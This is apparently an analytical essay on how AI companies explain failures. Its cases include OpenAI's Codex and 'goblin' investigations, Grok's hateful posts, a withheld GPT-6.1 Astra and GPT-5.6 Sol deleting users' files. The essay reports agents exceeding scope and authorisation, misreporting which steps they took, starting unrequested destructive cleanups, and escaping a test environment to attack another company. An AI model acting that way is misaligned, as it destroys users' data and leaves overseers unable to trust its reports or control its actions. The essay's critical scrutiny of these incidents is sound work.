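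OpenAI's main product measurements showed nothing wrong, and neither did its employees' own use of the tool. It assigned some of its best engineers to the question full time anyway. On Friday 24 October the Codex team announced a plan with three parts:

- Improve the command that users type to report a problem, so that engineers can link each report to particular servers.
- Reduce the possible causes. All employees would use exactly the same setup as the public, and engineers would audit recent changes meant to make the servers more efficient.
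- Run extra evaluations on each combination of servers and hardware.

A week later, Tibo (2025) reported the team's results in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*. Announcing the plan first was good practice because it let readers compare the plan with the outcome. A company that publishes only its results can leave out a line of inquiry that went badly, and nobody outside will know. The report covers all three parts of the plan.

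### How the team searched

Employees who use a different setup from customers can't notice a fault that exists only in the public one. Anthropic made a similar promise about its own staff six months later, after the Claude Code faults.

The engineers also reduced the ways two users' versions of Codex could differ. They removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on or off without a new release, and were working on 80 more. Sixty independent switches allow 2^60 combinations, about a billion billion, so nobody could test them all.

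The new feedback command shipped the day after the announcement. It let engineers trace a bad conversation through OpenAI's systems to the hardware that produced the answer, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. Meanwhile, a squad spent Monday to Friday proposing explanations and either rejecting each one or fixing the problem it had found.

The team also trained statistical models to relate hourly user retention to details of each request, such as the tool's version, the operating system, the hardware and the time of day. If people whose requests ran on one kind of hardware left sooner, that hardware might be producing worse answers. Retention is a rough guide, since people may keep using a tool after it gets worse, and users had returned more often to the flattering GPT-4o. But the team checked the result against evaluations on each type of hardware, and each gave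 the other some support.

| Finding | Size, according to OpenAI | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Some older hardware performed worse | "Slight"; no figure | Removed it |
| Quality falls each time Codex condenses a long conversation | No figure | Better summaries and a warning to users |
| After a failed edit, the model sometimes deletes a file and writes it again | "Some reports" | Limits on risky edits; correct the habit in later models |
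| The model retries slow tasks with ever longer time limits | A few sessions | Correct the habit in later models |
| Answers switch language in mid-sentence | Under 0.25% of sessions | Fix within days |
| Extra delay when checking a user's identity | Up to 50 milliseconds per request | Fix within days |
| Two stray line breaks in the description of the model's tools | No effect on performance | None needed |

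The language switching came from a bug in constrained sampling, a method that limits which tokens the model can choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced sequences unlike those the model had seen in training. In OpenAI's example, an English explanation of code ends in Korean.

The team ruled out several possible causes. They tested every version of the command-line tool from 0.40 onward and found no decline. Version 0.45 did equally well with about 10% fewer tokens. Turning on web search made no difference, nor did two months of changes to the prompts. Engineers also reviewed more than 100 code changes to the Responses API, the software that passes requests to the model, and compared the tokens it had sent over several months. The stray line breaks were the only difference they reported.

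### How far the Codex conclusion goes

OpenAI attributed the complaints to the smaller faults and to "a combination of shifts in behavior over time", some of them encouraged by new features. It also noticed that people were connecting Codex to more outside tools, and recommended simple setups and short conversations.

The best candidate in the report is what OpenAI calls compaction. When the context window is nearly full, the model summarises the conversation, and Codex clears the window and starts again from the summary. Details can get lost, and a second compaction may summarise the first summary. The timing fits, because OpenAI's Codex changelog lists automatic compaction among the new features of 15 September, the day GPT-5-Codex came out.

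The size of the effect depends on how many more sessions used compaction and how much worse those sessions went. As a hypothetical example, if the share of sessions with compaction rose from 5% to 15%, and these sessions failed ten percentage points more often than others, the overall success rate would fall by one percentage point. OpenAI said that the share had risen and that quality fell with each compaction, but it did not publish figures for either.

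The new model was a more obvious possible cause, since users dated the decline to its launch. But OpenAI published no comparison between GPT-5-Codex and the model people had used before. Two items in the table, the deleted files and the growing time limits, are behaviors of the model itself. On 6 November OpenAI released an update to GPT-5-Codex with more reliable file edits and fewer destructive actions. The model's weights therefore probably account for some of the complaints, but readers can't tell how many.

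Complaints continued in the forum thread after OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 18 November, and one user called that model the worst. Another user wrote that Codex worked "insanely well" and asked the others which product, which model and what kind of failure they meant. The complaints covered hanging tasks, poor code, ignored designs and usage limits, in both the web version and a code editor extension, so a single cause was unlikely to explain them all.

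### The fault that Fitch found

The October search also missed a fault that was already in the public version. On 8 January 2026 the programmer John Zachary Fitch reported it as issue 8945 on Codex's GitHub page. Fitch writes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that the fault shipped on 1 October 2025 in version 0.43.

When Codex runs a program such as Python, the program normally inherits the user's environment variables, which are named settings. One of them, LD_LIBRARY_PATH, lists folders where Linux programs look for shared code, such as fast routines for matrix arithmetic. Attackers can use such settings to make a program load malicious code, so OpenAI had added a routine that deleted them when Codex started. OpenAI's public description of the routine, *codex-process-hardening* (2025), mentions removing "dangerous environment variables".

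The programs that Codex then started also lacked these settings. On a computer that depended on them, Python could no longer find the fast routines, so it used slow ones without giving an error message. In Fitch's test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.239, or 11.3 times as long. Fitch also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times where work meant for a graphics chip ran on the main processor instead, but gives no timings for those.

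OpenAI accepted the finding within a day, and one of its engineers removed the routine from the command-line tool on 9 January. By then the fault had been public for about 100 days. In the release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI thanked Fitch and acknowledged "10x+ performance regressions". In a note attached to the fix, OpenAI explained that it had added the routine because it seemed prudent, not because of a known security problem. The company also cited issue 8472, whose lower number suggests that another user had raised a related problem earlier.

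OpenAI's October tests included the faulty versions. The tests may have missed the fault because the test machines didn't need the deleted settings, or because scores were based on the finished work and not on how long the tools took. Moving employees to the public version would have helped only if some of them had an affected computer setup. Engineers running a debug build, a version made for tracing faults, could not have seen the fault because OpenAI had left the routine out of those builds.

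Fitch's discovery does not overturn the October conclusion. Users' complaints began about two weeks before the faulty version came out. The fault slowed certain tools on certain computers but would not make the model itself write worse code. OpenAI had said only that it could find no large fault behind a consistent decline, and that may still be true.

The report's explanation for the growing time limits does look weaker. OpenAI attributed them to the persistence it had designed into the model, but a tool running at a tenth of its normal speed would also run out of time, and Fitch lists timeouts among the effects in another version of *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. Some of the sessions OpenAI examined may have had this fault, although neither OpenAI nor Fitch has published evidence that they did.

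Fitch also overstates the contrast with OpenAI. Fitch claims that OpenAI's team "investigated for weeks", but according to the report, the squad spent one week on a broader complaint. Fitch also claims to have "shipped the upstream fix", but an OpenAI engineer wrote it. The page has a section addressed to recruiters, which may explain the tone. The diagnosis was right, and Fitch could make it because outsiders could inspect the harness, though not the model's weights.

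### Counting goblins

The goblin search was easier to start than the Codex one because engineers could count how often a word appeared. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

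OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so the 175% rise could be from four mentions in a million answers to eleven. The company says the numbers did not look especially alarming at the time.

References to creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected phrases such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI investigated again and compared ChatGPT's personalities, which are optional styles that users could select. The system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", described a playful mentor and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

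Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers and 66.7% of its goblins. The difference in rate is larger than it looks:

- Nerdy answers: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7 times the average rate
- All other answers: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.34 times the average rate
- Ratio between them: 26.7 ÷ 0.34 = about 78

So Nerdy answers used the word "goblin" about 78 times as often as other answers did. But only one in 40 ChatGPT answers was Nerdy, and the rest still contained a third of all uses of the word.

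OpenAI argued that the word would have spread more evenly if it were a general internet trend. That is reasonable, but the ratio alone can't show that training was the cause. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games.

### The reward audit

OpenAI suspected that the cause was the training that teaches its models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex to compare reinforcement-learning answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

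Because the audit compared answers to the same task, differences between users or topics can't explain the result. OpenAI didn't say how many datasets it examined or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that can give 76.2% is 21, with higher scores for creature mentions in 16 of them. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more out of 21 would occur about once in 75 tries. One signal might still stand out by chance if the team had compared dozens of signals, but OpenAI already suspected personality training before it looked.

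The audit doesn't show whether the signal rewarded the word "goblin" itself or playful answers, some of which happened to mention goblins. OpenAI's wording supports both readings. It wrote that it had given "particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but its step-by-step account begins with a reward for playful style. A simple test would be to replace "goblin" with a duller word in an otherwise identical answer and score both versions, but OpenAI reported no such test.

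### How the habit spread to GPT-5.5

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But all the personalities share one set of weights, so training one can change the others. OpenAI tracked the two words during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions doubled from 78 to 156 per 10,000 answers with the prompt, they might double from one to two per 10,000 without it.

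The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. Even a mild preference can build up this way. OpenAI published no numbers for this step, so the following ones are invented. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers mention goblins, and that the company keeps 70% of those answers as examples but only 50% of the others. Goblins then appear in 2.8% of the examples. If each new model mentions goblins as often as its examples do, and the company selects the same way every time, the share reaches about 10% after five rounds.

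OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. This would explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, since the habit was by then in the model's weights. OpenAI did not say whether it had also used the Nerdy reward to train GPT-5.5 before removing that reward.

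An independent experiment makes this kind of spread more plausible. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a paper inspired partly by OpenAI's report, describes fine-tuning a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that always included the word "goblin". The researchers put the same persona description before every training example, then tested the model with other personas. The amount of spread varied widely, and tended to be smaller when the training persona was further from the model's default one, as measured by the model's internal activity. Nerdy was still a helpful assistant, so it may have been fairly close to ChatGPT's default. But the experiment trained the model to imitate examples, without a reward signal, so it tests only part of OpenAI's account.

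### Evidence for the cause

OpenAI supported this diagnosis much better than its account of GPT-4o's flattery, for which it published no measurements. The audit links the reward to the words, and the training records show that their use increased. The later steps in the diagnosis are less certain.

The parallel rise in mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt fits OpenAI's explanation, but something else in training could also have increased both. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the suspect reward to test its explanation. It wrote only that "the evidence suggests" the habit had transferred.

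OpenAI's chart shows that mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems that the reward caused the habit. The model's weights stayed the same, so if Nerdy users had simply switched to ordinary answers, mentions would have dropped to about a third of their former level whether or not the reward was the cause.

It is also unclear when the habit began. Gizmodo reported that some users had been noticing the creatures for at least a year, which would put the first sightings well before GPT-5.1. OpenAI conceded that the pattern may have started before November. If the earlier sightings came from the same habit, the Nerdy reward may only have amplified an existing quirk.

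### Was the fix superficial?

The public learned about the goblins from a line in Codex's code that OpenAI had added for GPT-5.5. It banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Users found the line, and Wired reported on it on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, assumed that the model would mention goblins a lot without the line, since companies usually keep such prompts short. OpenAI's report includes a command that starts Codex without the line, so anyone can check whether it does.

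A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *the goblins are the paperclips*, mocked the fix as "asking the model nicely not to do it". That is a fair description of the fix for GPT-5.5, though retraining a finished model to remove a harmless verbal habit would have been hard to justify. The post leaves out that OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, and both measures address the cause it had identified. But OpenAI's report gives no results from a model trained after these changes, so it contains no evidence that they worked.

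Filtering for creature words can miss other changes in the model's behaviour. A personal blog, *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, asks whether Nerdy's compliments and mentor's tone also increased. They may have, if the reward favoured playfulness in general, but OpenAI did not report checking. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters and got something more like a goblin, which a word filter would also miss.

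The LessWrong post also argues that people noticed the problem only because it showed up as a single searchable noun. A change in how often a model uses its tools, or in how confident it sounds, would be harder to spot. This fits what happened inside OpenAI, where the first check included "goblin" because one researcher had happened to see it. The post suggests that such hidden changes are probably much more common, but it offers no data.

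In a thread copied by the site frontpage, a Hacker News user called krackers asked why the Nerdy signal favoured goblins in the first place. The user assumed that another language model did the scoring, in which case somebody would have to explain that model's preference too. Another commenter guessed that the scorer had picked up a stereotype of nerds as fantasy fans. Mother Jones described the scores as rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI didn't say who or what had done the scoring. OpenAI could remove the signal without knowing why it favoured goblins, but would need to know that to avoid building the same preference into the next one.

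## Short statements in place of a full report: Grok, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI published an audit of its training data to explain its models' harmless tendency to mention goblins. For some much more serious failures, companies have offered only a thread on X, an interview or a promise to share more later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this for two failures of its chatbot Grok in 2025. OpenAI did the same in 2026, first when GPT-5.6 Sol deleted people's files and then when the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

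### Grok in May 2025: an unnamed employee

Grok answers people on X, the social network that Musk also owns. In May 2025 it began inserting false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans into replies on unrelated subjects. Grok seemed normal again the next day, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. xAI explained that an employee had altered the chatbot without permission, evading the company's code review, in which colleagues check a change before it goes live.

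The company did not identify the employee or disclose how the change worked. Grok told users that its system prompt contained an order to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real". Chatbots often invent things, so this is weak evidence, but it is better than a chatbot's guess about its own training because the system prompt is part of the text the model reads. In February 2025, Grok had revealed another politically sensitive instruction, added by an xAI engineer, to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

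xAI's promised fixes also point to the prompt. The company said it would stop employees from changing the system prompt without authorisation, add checks to its code review, monitor Grok constantly, and publish the prompt on GitHub. These measures address the weakness that let one person's change reach the public. But by leaving out the employee's role as well as the name, xAI kept readers from judging whether the measures would be enough. Tighter access would stop a junior engineer acting alone. It would do little about a senior manager with the power to approve the same change.

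xAI attributed a second problem to the same unauthorised change. When someone later asked Grok how many Jews Hitler had killed, it expressed doubt about the accepted figure of six million. An instruction about South Africa would not obviously have that effect, so the change may have been broader than Grok's description of it. Nobody outside xAI could check, because the company had not published the text.

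### Grok in July 2025: sixteen hours

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised in a thread on X late that Friday. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length from the thread, which is the most informative of the short statements. According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had changed an "upstream code path", meaning software that prepares the model's input. The update brought back instructions that xAI had meant to retire, and it was live for 16 hours.

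The company said it had found the harmful lines through ablations, experiments in which engineers remove parts of a system and see what changes. It published three:

- One said that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The third began, "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

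xAI wrote that these lines together made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its "core values" and repeat the attitudes of earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech.

Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. is 3 p.m. the next day, and staff had noticed the posts that morning. If both times are Pacific, Grok kept answering people for at least three hours after xAI knew something was wrong. xAI said it "immediately began investigating", but didn't explain why it left Grok running while it did so. It also didn't say how many offensive posts there were or why retired instructions were still in the code.

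Musk had given a different explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and so open to manipulation. Both explanations describe a chatbot that followed other people's lead too readily, but Musk put much of the responsibility on users who provoked it, while xAI blamed a faulty update. Engadget reports that some of the replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for, which Musk's explanation can't account for. xAI's explanation can account for some of them if earlier posts in the same thread were already hateful.

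A few days before the posts, Musk had also announced an update that would "significantly" improve Grok's answers. In its thread, xAI called the faulty change an accident but did not explain whether or how it was related to that update.

### Was the model at fault too?

xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The distinction matters because a fault in the weights may appear again under other instructions.

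The timing supports xAI's explanation, since the worst posts came within hours of the update. The ablations would also support it, but the company published no results from them. Grok's recovery can't show which change mattered, because xAI removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and revised the prompt.

The three lines ask for bluntness, imitation and an engaging manner, and none of them mentions Jews, Hitler or Nazism. A model with well-trained limits should be able to follow them without praising Hitler. If they could make Grok abandon its core values, those values were not very secure, and the instructions may have triggered a failure that the weights made possible. Giving the same lines and threads to several models, including later versions of Grok, and comparing the answers would be a useful test, but xAI reported no such test.

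A second problem in the same week showed that Grok's behaviour did not depend only on its instructions. Users noticed that Grok 4, which xAI had just introduced, looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Willison reproduced this. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Its prompt contained no instruction to do so, but it did contain an instruction to find sources representing all sides.

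Willison's best explanation was that the model associated itself with xAI and xAI with Musk, so it treated Musk's views as a guide to its own. When users instead asked whom "one" should support, the model consulted a range of sources and compared the arguments.

xAI conceded the point about the weights. By 13 July it had added a comment to the prompt calling this behaviour undesirable and promising that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later it announced new wording, which told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. None of this proves that the weights caused the posts of 8 July, which came from an earlier model. But it does make it harder to accept, without published tests, that the model played no part in them.

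### What a published prompt can prove

xAI published Grok's prompts, which gave outsiders a text to examine that most short statements don't provide. The Decoder could report that Grok 4's prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims if the evidence was good, although xAI had removed a similar permission from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts. Readers could also see that the new prompt instructed Grok to assume that media sources were biased, a political choice they might want to dispute.

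A published prompt also helps people rule out explanations. Grok 4's searches for Musk's views were surprising because readers could see that the prompt contained no instruction to make them. Without the text, most people would probably have suspected a secret instruction, like the one in February.

That inference works only if the published text is complete, and it may not be. xAI promised in May to publish the prompt, but in the July failure another piece of software added old instructions to what Grok received. Readers of the GitHub file can't verify that the company's servers use the same text, or that nothing else is added before it reaches the model.

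Programmers with access to the right version of Grok and the original threads could test part of xAI's account by running the model with and without the three lines. They would need the threads because xAI said that Grok had copied the tone of earlier posts. Even a successful test would not explain why the model's weights led it to respond to the lines as it did. Outsiders could not find that out because, as The Decoder pointed out, xAI had published no system cards and little about Grok's training data or how it shaped the model's behaviour.

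### GPT-6.1 Astra: worse than its predecessor, by an unknown amount

Outsiders have even less to examine when a company withholds a model, because they can't try it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as an improvement on GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed the report the same day.

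Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the explanation to the Journal and the BBC. OpenAI also gave journalists a statement from Jain, which ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes. The model had improved on "laziness", the industry's word for taking shortcuts or giving up too early. But it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within "scope and authorization" or for how it reported back to users on its work.

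Scope and authorisation concern what an agent may do on someone's behalf. A person who asks an agent to summarise their unpaid bills has not authorised it to pay them. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian summary of the Journal's report, adds that the model sometimes started a task without asking and tried to reach outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Mother Jones reports that Jain told the Journal the model was also less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken.

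Jain described a trade-off between these faults and laziness. Developers want an agent to keep going when it meets an obstacle, such as a missing password. But an agent trained to persist may look for a way around the obstacle when it should stop and ask. This explanation is useful and could apply to any company that trains agents, but OpenAI did not say whether the effort to reduce laziness had caused the other two faults.

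The statement contained no test scores. Kanchwala (2026) wrote in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, one for each problem. The rate of unauthorised actions could have risen from 1% to 1.2%, or from 1% to 10%. Readers also don't know what score OpenAI required, so they can't tell whether the company applied a fixed standard or made a judgment for this one model.

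Without a document to refer to, the press also described the model more harshly than Jain had. *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, a Reuters story in the Business Times, gave the Journal's finding as "higher levels of deception". The headline of Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, went further by including cheating, which Jain's quoted remarks do not mention. An agent may falsely report that work is finished because it is hiding a failure or because it has lost track of what it did. Both are dangerous to a user who relies on the report, but they probably need different remedies. A few transcripts from the tests would have helped readers tell them apart.

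Readers could also have confused the scrapped release with OpenAI's pause in training its most powerful models, which had become public that weekend. During a test, a model had exploited a flaw in network settings to get answers from an outside chatbot. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) explained that that model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI had written at length about safety before. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra described stricter isolation of the model and an alignment evaluation that could block the model's use inside the company. In August it released a 37-page technical report on how its agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The research firms METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day, although OpenAI had asked them to examine only one week of events, according to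 Fortune (2026). Companies write system cards for models they release and post-incident reports for harm that has happened, so a cancelled model like GPT-6.1 Astra needs neither.

### How independent experts reacted

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects comments for journalists that express approval of the decision and frustration at how little outsiders could learn about it. Fazl Barez, who leads the AI governance initiative at the Oxford Martin School, called it "great news" that a company would stop a release after poor safety tests, but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. When asked what "scope and authorisation" meant, he had to offer his own interpretation because OpenAI had not publicly defined the terms.

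Barez also warned that a developer can train a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault without removing the fault, so he wanted evidence that any improvement held in other situations. According to InfoCity, OpenAI planned to reuse the basis of GPT-6.1 Astra in further rounds of reinforcement learning and to study the root causes of its problems. If so, the missing scores are the baseline against which outsiders could judge Astra's successors.

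Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and thought it strange that anyone would debate it. But he said the information released so far didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm, and that agents working in groups can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed the move as a small step and asked for enforceable government rules.

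ITPro reported that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally after cancelling its release. Many of that summer's incidents had occurred during companies' own tests, so a model can cause harm even if it is never released.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the deleted files

Two months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, which had a milder form of the same weakness. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the model went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, "though absolute rates remain low". Within days of the July 2026 launch, three developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, had destroyed their data. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, reports their complaints alongside OpenAI's test findings. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, gives further details.

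| Developer | What the developer lost | What reportedly happened | Does OpenAI's explanation fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Shumer | Nearly every file on a Mac | The model was doing a cleanup task | Probably |
| Joey Kudish | Files in the home directory, later recovered from backups | After finishing the job, the model began a cleanup nobody had requested and gave a wrong path to a second agent | In part |
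| Bruno Lemos | A production database, the live data behind a product | The model decided to run "destructive integration tests" | Apparently not |

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained the problem on 16 July in a post on X, copied by Willison (2026). He said the team had investigated "a handful of reports" of the model unexpectedly deleting files. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computers without a sandbox (which confines a program to a limited area) and without the automatic review that checks risky commands.

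The mistake involved HOME, an environment variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder. Sottiaux said that the model tried to create a temporary folder by changing HOME to point to it, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This could happen if the model changes HOME for a single command and later runs a separate command to delete whatever HOME points to. By then, HOME points to the real folder again, so the second command erases the user's documents.

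Sottiaux confirmed the deletions, described one mechanism and named the riskiest settings. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), which quotes more of his statement, reports that he also promised safer instructions, more safeguards and a detailed postmortem within days. He said such deletions happen "extremely rarely".

He gave no number of cases or sessions to support that. A commenter on Slashdot objected that most people who lose files don't post about it, and that some can't because of agreements with their employers. OpenAI has better information than its critics, since it can search for deletion commands in whatever session records it keeps. But "a handful" was the number of reports the team had investigated, not the number of people affected.

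"Honest mistake" also annoyed readers, one of whom replied that a language model has no capacity for honesty. More practically, the phrase covers only half of what the developers described. Deleting the wrong folder may be a slip, but starting a cleanup that nobody requested, as in Kudish's case, is a failure to stay within the task. What happened to Lemos's database seems to be entirely a failure of this second kind, and the HOME explanation doesn't account for it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* connects the incidents with a passage in the system card, where OpenAI had warned that the model could take destructive actions instead of asking the user. Prompts urging it to be especially persistent made this worse, the same tension Jain described in September.

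Others soon went further than Sottiaux, who had not claimed that the settings explained every case or that the damage was global. His "most commonly" became "almost always" in Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. Vaughan wrote that every reported deletion had happened with full access and no sandbox. AI-generated text in the OECD's incident database entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), describes the incidents as affecting "users globally".

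An earlier model in Codex had also caused such losses. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a student reported that Codex, then running GPT-5.4, began erasing the whole drive when asked to delete unnecessary files from one project, and removed about 700 gigabytes. A single report can't establish the cause, but it suggests that OpenAI needed to look beyond how one model handled one variable.

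### Did the promised postmortem appear?

Two second-hand summaries describe a further account Sottiaux gave in August. According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, OpenAI had instructed Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME, tightened the automatic checks on dangerous deletions, and added reinforcement learning to discourage destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), dated 20 August and based on The Decoder's reporting, adds that Codex now verifies what a deletion command will erase before running it.

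It is unclear whether OpenAI considered this the postmortem it had promised. It came about five weeks after the first statement. The summaries do not include a count of affected users, an explanation for Lemos's database, or an account of how OpenAI had weighed the known risk before launch.

The fixes reveal something about the cause. By retraining the model, OpenAI treated the problem as lying partly in the weights, as well as in permissions and instructions. Renascence also reports that the company closed a way for users to enter full-access mode by accident. In July, several Slashdot commenters had blamed the victims for switching off the default protections, but if people could turn on full access by accident, some of them may not have known they had taken that risk.

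### When a short statement is reasonable

The main advantage of a short statement is speed. Sottiaux's first post appeared within days of the complaints and told people which settings to avoid. If OpenAI had waited five weeks to publish everything together, more users might have lost their files. A short statement that keeps to known facts also avoids confident mistakes like the OpenAI employee's first diagnosis of GPT-4o's flattery.

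Legal risk is another reason to keep quiet. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, claiming that it knowingly released unsafe products. In September the state asked for an injunction to stop the company from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party, according to Mother Jones. A detailed record of what staff knew about a model could help the plaintiffs in a case like that, although evidence of a cancelled launch might help the defence. There is no direct evidence that legal risk influenced what Jain said.

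A short statement is easier to justify for GPT-6.1 Astra than for Grok or GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI stopped the release before customers could use the model. If every cancelled launch led to a long public report, companies might cancel fewer launches or cancel them without telling anyone. Barez made the related point that companies should be able to hold back without others treating it as an obstacle to progress.

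The need to respond quickly and uncertainty about what happened justify a short first statement, but both reasons weaken once the company has investigated. xAI had already run its ablations when it posted its thread, and OpenAI had Astra's test scores when it cancelled the launch, so both could have published their results. OpenAI had followed its short first post on GPT-4o with a long one in three days, and in September 2025 Anthropic published a technical report eight days after a status notice. Legal risk can last for years, so a company that keeps its statement short for legal reasons may never publish a longer account.

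## What the reports contain and what they omit

xAI's thread on Grok was short, but even the long reports have gaps. Finding those gaps requires a list of what a report ought to contain. Software engineers have such lists for outages, and since 2025 several groups of researchers have proposed others for harm caused by AI.

### What a full report should record

Google's template has fields for impact, trigger, root cause, detection, timeline and follow-up work. Atlassian, which sells incident management software, has a more demanding template in its *Incident postmortem process*. It has fields for the number and share of customers affected, and the number of support tickets and social media posts the fault produced. The team also records how it detected the fault, how it could have halved the detection time, and whether earlier incidents had the same root cause. Each corrective action needs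 a person responsible and a deadline.

Both templates assume that a service has stopped working properly. Researchers who study AI incidents start from harm to people, so they propose different fields:

- Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, offer a form with three dates (start, detection and end), the number of users and non-users affected, the economic damage, the kinds of harm and the suspected causes. Possible causes include the organisation itself and gaps in its governance. Whoever fills in the form marks each date and number as known, estimated or unknown.
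- Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want the exact model version, its settings, the tools it used and a redacted log of what it read and did. Developers would keep the full logs, along with a record of changes to each version, and show them to investigators on request.
- *FLARE-AI* (2026), an audit of existing forms for reporting AI flaws, includes how somebody discovered the problem and what evidence they attached.
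- *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) adds causes, severity and separate types of harm to the fields that public incident databases already use.

Researchers and officials disagree about how much a report should explain. Sidhu and colleagues compared three frameworks. The European Commission's form initially requires only a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves root causes to a final report. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology want detailed categories of cause from the start. A first report may only need to flag an incident for investigation, but the explanations AI companies publish are usually final, so it is fair to hold them to the fuller standard.

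Many failed updates would not count as AI incidents under the OECD's definition, which requires harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A programming tool that loses track of its plan may cause none of these harms. A checklist for failed updates therefore has to draw on both traditions. It also needs to cover compensation, which none of these templates includes. Customers asked for refunds after Claude's decline in 2025.

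### Six explanations against the checklist

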